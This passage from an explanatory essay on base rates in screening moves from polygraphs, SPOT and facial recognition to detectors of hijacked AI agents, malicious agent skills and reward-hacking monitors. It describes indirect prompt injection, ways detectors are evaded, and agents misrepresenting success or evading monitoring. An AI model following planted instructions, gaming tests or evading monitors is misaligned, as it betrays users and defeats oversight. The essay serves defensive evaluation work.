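| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies, or about 200 people per spy. The second threshold leaves only 41 people to investigate and classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

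Low precision can't fully explain that verdict, because an employee who fails at the second threshold is about as likely to be a spy as a recalled American woman is to have cancer. But the polygraph misses most of the spies at this threshold, and, as the committee pointed out, there is no better test to use next. It wrote that medicine only occasionally screens populations in which a disease is very rare, and that when it does, either the first test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a more accurate follow-up exists. An investigation may prove that someone is a spy, but it can rarely rule that out. The committee therefore advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

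The same test does much better with criminal suspects. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. For a weaker test, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a detection rate of 50%, the committee calculated that a suspect who fails has an 81% probability of being guilty if half of all suspects are, while an employee who fails has a 0.4% probability of being a spy if one employee in 1,000 is. Police officers who find the polygraph useful may well be right, but the National Research Council warned that their experience doesn't justify using it to screen staff.

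Real polygraphs probably do worse than in these examples. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, such as mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a particular act. A screening examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information, and honest people may be unsure of the answer. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying. Spies have a strong incentive to learn countermeasures, some of which worked in laboratory tests.

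### Data mining for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials considered searching large collections of personal records for signs of terrorist planning. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that predictive data mining, which searches everyone's records for patterns that might indicate a terrorist, would fail. Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They did not object to what they called subject-based analysis, in which investigators start from a known suspect and trace links to other people.

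They first argued that nobody knows what pattern to look for. Banks build models of credit card fraud from many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and attackers plan and carry out each one differently. Investigators could look for unusual behaviour instead, but many innocent people behave unusually, and terrorists could evade the search by behaving normally.

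Their second argument was that data mining would produce too many false positives. They used an example from the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, in which a system with 99% accuracy searches a population of nearly 300 million for the 19 hijackers. It would flag about 3 million people, or some 158,000 for each hijacker. They compared this with a disease test that sends ten healthy people for a biopsy for every sick one. The comparison makes medicine look worse than it is, since mammography uses further imaging to spare most recalled women a biopsy. But to answer the argument about false positives, a defender of data mining would have to name a second step for 3 million suspects that is as cheap and informative as that imaging.

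Jonas and Harper also described a real attempt to find terrorists by Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint. Shortly after the attacks, he searched the company's records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, and five of the hijackers were on it. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99% of the names were wrong.

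That is a weak objection to the list. Five hijackers in 1,200 names is one in 240, and if the FBI had received such a list in August 2001, checking every name would have been well worth the effort. Their other objection, that Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known, is much better. His success is weak evidence that he could have found them beforehand, and the next group of attackers might share few of those characteristics. A search that selects people partly by religion also puts the burden of its false alarms on one community.

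The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar conclusion, calling the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. The committee agreed that fraud detection works, but explained that it uses highly structured databases and improves through constant use. Terrorists hide their identities and disguise their activities, and the records about them are often of poor quality. When an agency merges files from different sources, it can attach one person's history to another person's name, so a clerical error can make someone a suspect.

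Neither publication rejected all data analysis. Two of the hijackers were already suspects, and Jonas and Harper showed that several of the others shared addresses, phone numbers or a credit card with them or with one another. A search that starts from a known suspect covers a small group in which accomplices are relatively common. This raises the base rate before anyone applies a test, as does limiting HIV testing to a high-risk group.

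### Behaviour detection at airports

Under the US Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) SPOT programme, officers watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each. Passengers whose scores passed a threshold went to extra questioning and a search, and those who passed a second threshold went to the police. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times.

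GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) covers a little over four years, during which about 2 billion passengers boarded flights at airports with the programme. Officers sent 151,943 of them for extra screening and 14,104 to the police, who arrested 1,083. The most common grounds were immigration offences, outstanding warrants and fraudulent documents. TSA officials could not link any of the arrests to terrorism or to a threat against aviation.

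SPOT's false-alarm rate was very low compared with other screening. Officers picked out about one passenger in 13,000, whereas US radiologists recall about one woman in eight. But terrorists are so rare among air passengers that even this rate produced about 150,000 referrals without a known success. GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. It proposed that TSA study security video of them to learn whether they had shown any of the behaviours its officers looked for.

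There was little reason to expect that they had. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies of whether people can recognise deception from behaviour, and put average accuracy at 54%, barely better than chance. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had commissioned a study in which SPOT found more high-risk passengers than random selection did. But the study counted passengers as high-risk for offences such as carrying fraudulent documents, so it could not show whether SPOT would find terrorists. GAO also objected that the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, and that some airports had excluded certain kinds of passenger from the random selection.

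By then the programme had cost about $900 million. GAO recommended limiting its funding until TSA had better evidence, but the department refused, disputing GAO's analysis. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that TSA had since reduced the funding and shortened its list of behaviours to 36. TSA cited 178 sources to support the new list, but only three contained valid evidence, and those three covered eight of the behaviours.

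TSA also had little chance to learn from its results. It passed some 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but officials told GAO that they rarely, if ever, heard the results. Breast screening registries, by contrast, match mammograms with later cancer diagnoses, so they can count both false alarms and cancers that appear after a clear result. Tumours also don't change their appearance in response to what radiologists learn, so lessons from old cases remain useful for new ones.

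### The case for screening anyway

An alarm with low precision can still be useful if a miss would do enough harm. A terrorist attack can kill thousands of people, so a government might reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms to prevent one. Similarly, 200 investigations may be justified if they catch a spy.

This argument is sound, but it depends on an investigation that can tell the spy from the other 199 people. Without one, the agency must either keep all 200 or remove 199 loyal employees along with the spy. The National Research Council considered the second option a security threat too, because agencies would lose people they need and deter others from joining. The argument works better for dangerous objects. Searching a bag shows within a few minutes whether it contains a bomb. The extra screening under SPOT could establish this too, but it could not determine what a passenger with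 a harmless bag was planning.

Polygraph screening may also deter spies from applying for a job, and an employee who believes the machine works may confess. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably have some value of this kind, even when the threshold is set so that almost everyone passes. It added that this benefit depends on people believing in the test, whatever its accuracy, and that managers who also believe in it may relax other precautions.

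Privacy can also be an argument for prediction, because a government that doesn't know whom to watch may watch everyone. Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, argued that predictive methods could direct attention to the likeliest threats and reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring. This could be true if the alternative is close monitoring of the whole population. But prediction itself needs data on everyone, and if the alternative is to follow leads from known suspects, prediction brings more innocent people under scrutiny. According to *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism*, the US government has still expanded its use of machine learning across national security, especially since 2018.

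### Live facial recognition

The best results in security screening come from a system with a much narrower task. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to a match. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from these deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The system scanned more than 3 million faces in that period and wrongly flagged 10 people, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers ignored four of the alerts and spoke briefly to the other six people. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives the most recent figures, which are 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in a year and over 2,100 arrests in total.

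Ten false alerts in 3 million faces is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 300,000. The 962 arrests were about one per 3,100 faces. If each arrest followed a correct alert, correct alerts were around a hundred times as common as false ones, and precision was at least about 99%.

The system achieves this because it only has to decide whether a face matches a photograph, rather than judge what a stranger intends. The police already have other grounds for listing each person, and wanted suspects far outnumber terrorists. An officer can also check an alert on the spot by looking at the person and asking for identification, so the follow-up is nearly as decisive as a biopsy and much quicker.

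In 2020, a deployment at Oxford Circus produced eight alerts, only one of them correct, according to The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. That is about one false alarm per 1,200 faces scanned. The rate in 2024–2025 was more than 200 times lower, though the 2020 figure comes from a single deployment.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee high precision. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at some of London's busiest stations and scanned more than 330,000 faces. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the trial produced one false alert and no correct ones. The trial's false-alarm rate was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but its precision was zero. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of arrests per face scanned,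 it would have led to about 100 arrests. The number of alerts alone can't show whether few people on the watchlist passed through the stations or the cameras missed them.

The Metropolitan Police's figures have the same gap. They count the people the system flagged wrongly, but not those on the watchlist it missed. An operator can always reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the false-alert rate doesn't include the misses this causes. A correct alert also doesn't necessarily identify a dangerous person. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, said most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

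The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about once in 18 times. If a third were, this would happen about once in 300 times.

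A false-alert rate also doesn't measure the burden on the millions of people whom the system scans and clears. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) describes a report in which Garbett, a Green Party member of the Assembly, warned that the police were using the technology without clear legal authority. The force won a judicial review of its use of the technology, and its commissioner took the ruling as confirmation that the force was acting lawfully. Even so, critics of mass scanning object to the scanning itself, and high precision protects people only from mistaken alerts.

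### When screening for something rare has worked

Screening has worked under two different sets of conditions. In London's facial recognition, the false-alarm rate is far below the share of wanted people in the crowd, so an initial alarm is usually correct. In mammography, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 20 times lower for half of the recalled women to have cancer. The programme therefore depends on further tests that clear most healthy women with a tolerable burden and give the rest a definite answer. Polygraph screening and SPOT had neither a low enough false-alarm rate nor follow-up tests of this kind.

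Credit card fraud also meets the second set of conditions. A bank can ask the cardholder about a suspicious payment and usually settle the matter in minutes. It also learns which alarms were true, so it can keep improving its model. Fraudsters adapt, but they commit enough fraud for the bank to notice when their methods change. Terrorist attacks can be years apart, so terrorists can change their methods before a model has any new attacks to learn from.

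Narrowing the population first can make up for a mediocre test. The polygraph is useful with suspects because other evidence has already raised the base rate to somewhere near half. Narrowing only works if the selection uses information that the test doesn't, such as a witness or a shared address. It also misses spies whom nobody suspects, because they never take the test.

For screening to be useful, finding a case early must also improve the outcome. Mammography is worthwhile only if doctors can treat the cancers it finds more successfully than they could have later, and an arrest at a camera van is useful because the police were already looking for that person. An agency that flags a possible terrorist but has no evidence to act on gains little, even if the alarm is correct. It can watch the suspect, but it has to divide its staff among everyone it has flagged, most of whom are innocent.

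## Why test scores for agent detectors say little about their alarms

An AI agent calls tools, such as mail clients, payment services and web browsers, and reads what they return. An attacker who plants instructions in what the agent reads, for instance in an email, may get it to send data or money to the wrong place. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent still has to act through its tools, so researchers have built detectors that check its trace, the record of its tool calls, for signs that it is following an attacker's instructions.

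Developers test these detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of traces labeled as attacked or benign. A benchmark needs many attacks, because a handful would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets containing both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share, six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one covered attackers who adapt to the detector. The search for evaluations was not systematic, so better ones may exist.

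Nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%. These are rates of misbehaviour, not hijacking, which may be much rarer.

### Twelve false alarms for each true one

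Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces from five domains, including banking and email. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and didn't adjust it afterwards. One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, whose inputs included tool names and trace length. It caught 77% of the attacks in the test data and flagged 19% of the benign traces, with an AUROC of 0.879.

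The test data contained about as many attacked traces as benign ones, so about 80% of the alarms were true. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of them would be true. An analyst responsible for 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, would receive 203 alarms, of which about 15 would be for hijacked sessions. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only one alarm in 250 would be true.

A neural network that read the tool calls in order had a modestly higher AUROC, 0.936, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was three times as high, at 24%, because of its lower false-alarm rate of 4.5%. However, it caught fewer attacks, 68% instead of 77%.

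### The mix of benign cases

The 19% false-alarm rate is an average over two groups with very different rates. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign traces but 38.7% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the benign test data. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign traces were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. With only ordinary benign traces, the attack rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.6% to cause the same fall in precision.

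An operator therefore needs to know which benign cases were used to measure a published false-alarm rate. Hard negatives could be common in some companies because the ordinary work of coding agents often resembles an intrusion. The detector also flagged 21.8% of traces in which an attack had failed. Those alarms are false only if the operator doesn't want to hear about failed attempts.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitors for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Because an agent that tries honestly and fails can look much like one that cheats, the paper reports false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. Its main criterion allowed a monitor to flag up to 20% of honest failures. If 2% of runs involved hacking and the rest were honest failures, at most 9% of the runs flagged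 by a monitor at that limit would involve hacking.

### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues next hid the names of some of AgentDrift's 103 tools from the detectors during testing, so the detectors treated those tools as unknown. With every name hidden, the logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the neural network's from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, a detector that flags 65.7% of benign traces has a precision of at most 3%, even if it catches every attack.

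The alarms rose because neither model's training data included unknown tools. The logistic regression counts how often an agent calls each tool in its training data. If an agent calls none of those tools, all the counts are zero, and the zeros add the same constant to the score of every such trace. When the researchers left a whole domain and its tools out of the training data, this constant multiplied the model's odds of an attack by five to seven for every trace from that domain, benign or not. The neural network had an input reserved for unknown tools, but no training example had used it.

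The researchers fixed the problem in the neural network by replacing a fifth of the tool names in its training data with the marker for an unknown tool. Its false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many names they hid, and it ranked traces with familiar tools as well as before.

Unfamiliar domains can also make a detector less accurate when its training has no such gap. Another model represented each step by the meaning of its text, so it could process new tool names. Its false-alarm rate still rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of five unfamiliar domains, and its detection rate fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. With a 10.6% false-alarm rate and a 2% attack rate, precision could not exceed 16%.

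An operator can raise the threshold until the number of alerts looks normal again, but this may only hide the problem. When the researchers did this for the original neural network in the unfamiliar domains with a 2% attack rate, the network caught just 12% to 27% of attacks.

AgentDrift is an extreme test because its domains have no tools in common, while real agents usually share some. Still, an agent in an open setting will often meet counterparts with tools that its detector wasn't trained on.

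### What the near-perfect detectors had learned

A detector that only weighed the words in each trace had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and flagged none of the 825 benign test traces. Abbasi and colleagues then applied it to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. Its AUROC fell to 0.520, close to chance, and it raised no alarms.

The other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.513. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of AgentDojo's benign traces and 22.5% of its hijacked ones, a likelihood ratio of 1, so an alarm was no evidence that a trace was hijacked. When the researchers trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo itself, AUROCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. Most of the designs could therefore learn to separate AgentDojo's hijacked traces from its benign ones, but training on AgentDrift did not teach them to do so.

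The near-perfect scores came partly from how the benchmarks were built. AgentDrift used a different template for each category of trace, so the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary benign training traces, 5% of attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Removing digits barely changed the detector's score, because many other words also differed between the templates.

In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no benign ones. A rule that searched only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appeared in 94.7% of traces in which the attack failed, so the rule detected injections whether or not they had hijacked the agent. An attacker could probably evade the rule by using other words.

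Some detectors also relied on the length of the tools' output, part of which the attacker writes. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text in AgentDrift cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77% to 3% and the neural network's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

Security researchers have made such mistakes before. Abbasi and colleagues cite Arp and colleagues' 2022 catalogue of pitfalls in applying machine learning to computer security, which includes sampling bias and spurious correlations. A precision figure from a test set that is half attacks reflects sampling bias when applied to ordinary traffic, and a detector that relies on the token "2026" has learned a spurious correlation. Axelsson had suspected a similar flaw in the DARPA evaluation.

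### A monitor that worked on both benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training on either benchmark. It has a language model read the original request and everything the agent has done, and judge whether the newest step serves some other purpose. It never reads the tools' output, so the wording and length of the planted text don't affect it directly. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

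Despite their nearly equal AUROCs, the two versions had very different false-alarm rates. The Llama version flagged 17.3% of AgentDojo's benign traces, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. The Claude version flagged 3.8%, which gives a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. The 95% interval for that second estimate is wide, from 20% to 59%, partly because there were only 392 benign traces.

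The Claude version did better than the Llama version on AgentDojo but worse on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31.3% of benign traces. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDrift was 5.4%, against 7.3% for the Llama version. An operator who chose between them using the AgentDojo results might therefore pick the worse one for its own traffic. The AgentDojo results may also be too favourable to both, because Meta had evaluated the monitor on that benchmark.

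### Groups in which one agent reasons differently

Some detectors compare agents with one another. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for groups of agents that answer questions together. It converts each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents the reply's meaning, combines this with information about the agent's neighbours and the whole group, and gives the highest scores to the agents that differ most from the rest. The system then cuts those agents off. The detector trains only on normal conversations, so it needs no examples of attacks.

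An agent can differ from its group without being hostile. In one test, agents had to estimate the chance that a student would have to hand in his homework. The detector BlindGuard flagged some benign agents that laid out the calculation in an unusual format or added their own assumptions. Some hostile agents escaped detection by staying on topic and raising plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model. Agents from different developers would probably vary more in style, which could produce more false alarms.

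The main tests could not measure how often BlindGuard raises false alarms when attacks are rare. Every group contained three hostile agents, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a group with no hostile agents, the same rule would produce three false alarms every time. Miao and colleagues also ran tests without attacks and found that the accuracy of the groups' answers barely changed. This shows that the groups could do without the agents they lost, but it doesn't show that the detector left benign agents alone.

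Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) retested BlindGuard in *When Agents Go Rogue*, using stealthier attacks with between 0% and 40% of the agents hostile. It flagged 30% to 35% of benign agents when the group worked in rounds, and 52% to 56% when each agent worked at its own pace. The results varied widely between runs, and the researchers were comparing BlindGuard with their own detector. They also found that cutting agents off does more damage when each has a special role. In one such test, groups under attack completed 66% of their tasks with BlindGuard and 96% with a method that corrected suspected agents instead of removing them.

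Xu and colleagues' own detector, AcMAS, flagged only 4% to 7% of benign agents. It reads activations, the internal numerical states of the language model behind each agent. An operator can read the activations of its own agents if they run on open models, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar agent usually has no access to the other's activations.

### AI auditors

Operators increasingly use language models to review their agents' actions, because people cannot read all the records. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, and its staff were still unsure whether the models' reports were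 accurate.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, which is little help in predicting how the models would do on other logs unless the base rate is known. With a detection rate of 98%, the same precision could come from a false-alarm rate of 3% if 2% of logs contained reward hacking, or 37% if 20% did.

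*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests an auditor in which a language model labels an agent's actions as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones count as an alarm. The auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe traces and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A second version used rules to decide when to call the language model, and the researchers tuned the rules and the model's instructions together. It caught 72.8% of unsafe traces, but it halved the false-alarm rate to 5.9% and used less than a third as many tokens. The second version therefore has higher precision when attacks are rare.

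### Questioning agents on a social network

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a detector for social networks whose members are AI agents. A hostile agent may write harmless-looking posts while secretly promoting a product or trying to get other agents to reveal passwords. Bot-Mod reads a post and asks its author up to three questions. It then calculates how likely each answer would be if the agent had each of five possible intentions, one benign and four malicious, and uses a version of Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each intention.

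In communities that had played no part in its calibration, Bot-Mod caught 58.3% of malicious agents, flagged 7.0% of benign ones and had a precision of 87%. But about 45% of the test items came from malicious agents. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be

0.01 × 0.583 / (0.01 × 0.583 + 0.99 × 0.070) = 0.078

or about 8%. In the communities used for calibration, both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate were higher, and precision at a 1% base rate would be 7%. The network would also send Bot-Mod only posts that had passed a filter for openly harmful content, which would make hostile agents rarer among the authors it questions.

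Bot-Mod's use of Bayes' theorem does not solve this problem, because its probabilities are calibrated on data in which 37% of items were malicious. It flags an agent when its estimated probability of malice is at least 50%. If those estimates were accurate at a base rate of 37%, an estimate would have to reach about 98% before an alarm was more likely true than false at a base rate of 1%. In the tests, when Bot-Mod assigned a probability of at least 98% to either verdict, malicious or benign, that verdict was correct only 93% of the time.

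A detector's main test score can also improve while its false-alarm rate gets worse. Al-Lawati and colleagues mainly compare methods by a version of F1, which combines precision and detection rate. When they replaced the language model behind Bot-Mod with Mistral-7B, the score in unfamiliar communities rose from 0.684 to 0.712, but the false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 40%. At a base rate of 1%, the Mistral-7B version would have a precision of at most 2.5%.

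The same calculation lets us compare the other detectors, although their benchmarks differ in difficulty. The figures for BlindGuard and AcMAS come from one of Xu and colleagues' tests with groups of agents working in rounds.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard, retested | 63% | 30% | 2% |
| Logistic regression on AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 4% |
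| AlignmentCheck with Llama, on AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 5% |
| AI auditor, original version | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| Bot-Mod, unfamiliar communities | 58% | 7% | 8% |
| AI auditor, tuned version | 73% | 6% | 11% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, on AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 19% |
| AcMAS | 95% | 4% | 19% |

A detector needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its alarms to be true at this base rate. The two best detectors in the table have ratios of about 23 and 24, so their false-alarm rates would have to fall to about a quarter of their current levels.

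## Scanning public registries for malicious agent skills

An agent skill is a downloadable package of instructions and code that gives an AI agent a new ability, such as sending email. Developers share skills through public registries. A skill usually runs with all the permissions of the user who installs it, so a malicious one can steal passwords or make the agent copy every email to a stranger. Most skills are benign. Researchers have scanned whole registries, and their results show how detectors perform outside a benchmark.

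### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that did not vet their listings. They searched the files for 14 patterns associated with attacks, such as code that reads passwords or sends data to an outside server, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions in the text. These checks flagged 4,287 skills.

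They then ran each flagged skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could record its network traffic and file access, and planted fake passwords for it to steal. In these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share later confirmed as malicious |
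|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by patterns or language model | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Suspicious behaviour when run | 762 | 20.6% |

Even after two automated stages, four out of five remaining skills were false alarms. Most of these were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

An existing Cisco scanner, which only matched patterns, had a precision of at most 1.1%, meaning at least 90 false alarms for each true one. That limit assumes it caught every malicious skill. The scanner mistook a standard Python text-search function for one that runs arbitrary code, and it treated made-up passwords in test files as real leaks.

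Liu and colleagues contrast the 1.1% with a precision of 99.6% for their own pipeline and call this a 90-fold improvement. But the 99.6% comes from a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious, and the benign half had already passed the pipeline's first stage. Even if the test's error rates were accurate, they would give a precision of only about 28% at a base rate of 0.16%.

### How many skills were really malicious

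Liu and colleagues describe their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. Each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a malicious skill could escape detection by waiting for a certain date or by acting only on a company's real server. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run in the sandbox. If one in a thousand of those were malicious, the total would rise by about 94.

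The researchers also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills they had flagged but not confirmed. They classified 1.9% as attacks the sandbox had missed, which suggests about 78 more malicious skills and a base rate of 0.24%. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that take effect only under conditions that did not arise in the sandbox.

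The paper's appendix calls this last group "dormant malware". If that is right, the registries held about 4,100 malicious skills, or 4% of the collection, and the first stage had a precision of 95% instead of 3.7%. This is hard to believe, because ordinary software contains a lot of code that runs only under certain conditions, so a dormant trigger is weak evidence of intent. The review also put legitimate tools at 4.9% of the unconfirmed skills, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that most of the 605 skills they rejected after the sandbox stage were benign tools. Those tools alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed skills.

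Some of the 157 skills may not have been malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They reclassified 34 as benign and considered the other 28 either risky without malicious intent or too unclear to judge. Liu and colleagues had taken the registries' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation that they were malicious. With 95 malicious skills, the base rate would be 0.10%.

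0.16% is therefore a reasonable working estimate, but the true share could be somewhat lower or several times higher. The estimate also depends heavily on one publisher, who uploaded 85 of the 157 skills, each impersonating a different brand.

### The detectors that registries use

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 1,477 skills, 60% of them malicious. Registries use four of the detectors, and the other two are community tools. The best overall was the community tool skill-vetter, which instructs a language model to review a skill before installation. With Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. The best detector that a registry uses was a newer version of Cisco's scanner that adds a language model. It missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of benign ones.

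Suppose a registry ran skill-vetter on a collection with Liu and colleagues' base rate of 0.16%. Its precision would be

0.0016 × 0.930 / (0.0016 × 0.930 + 0.9984 × 0.063) = 0.023

or about 2.3%. For 98,380 skills, that means about 146 true alarms and 6,200 false ones, or some 42 false alarms for each true one. Cisco's scanner would have a precision of 0.8%, with about 117 false alarms for each true one.

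The rule-based detector built by ClawHub, a large registry, flagged none of the 591 benign skills in the test, so its precision on the benchmark was 100%, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills. Its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.5%, since a detector with that rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 591. At that rate, precision in the example would again be only about 2%.

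### Why benign skills set off alarms

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 of the findings behind the detectors' false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. Nearly half of these findings concerned a skill's normal communication with a service. For example, one skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked for sending its access key to the company that issued it.

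Another 19% concerned code that an attacker could exploit by controlling its input. But in most of these cases, the input came only from the user or local files, or the detector had misclassified harmless text as a dangerous command. In 10%, the detector flagged wording that sounded manipulative, such as one skill's instruction not to ask permission before "phase 3", which was just the next step of the task.

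Many of these alarms resemble the benign triggers in security operations centres. The detector correctly detects that a skill reads a password but doesn't properly check whether the skill needs it. Changing the severity of such findings won't solve the problem, because they are common in both malicious and benign skills. One rule about undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

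Better instructions can prevent many false alarms. Yang and colleagues told skill-vetter to distinguish operations that serve a skill's purpose from those that don't, and not to dismiss an attack just because it consists of text. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on one set of 150 new benign skills fell from 66 to 9. The detector also missed fewer attacks.

### One scanner with four false-alarm rates

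Published error rates for the same scanner differ widely. The table compares four tests of Cisco's scanner run with a language model. One is Yang and colleagues' test, and the others come from *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026).

| Test | Benign skills | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 0.16% base rate |
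|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 591 from seven datasets | 95% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 94 popular skills | 96% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | 4,000 most downloaded | 93% | 37% | 0.4% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 60 | 85% | 67% | 0.2% |

The tests used different language models, which accounts for some of the variation. The choice of benign skills probably matters too. Guo and colleagues used the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, because false alarms about them would affect the most users and attackers impersonate them most often. They considered this the most demanding test of false alarms.

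In Yang and colleagues' test set, some benign skills were much harder to classify correctly than others. The set included the 34 skills that Liu and colleagues had called malicious but Yang and colleagues had reclassified as benign. The published scores imply that skill-vetter flagged 8 of these 34 (24%), compared with about 5% of the other benign skills.

A benign test set can also be too easy for a particular detector. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, flagged only 4 of Guo and colleagues' 4,000 benign skills. But all 4,000 had passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal, so the screening had probably removed many of the skills that VirusTotal would have flagged.

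### Field scans with far fewer false alarms

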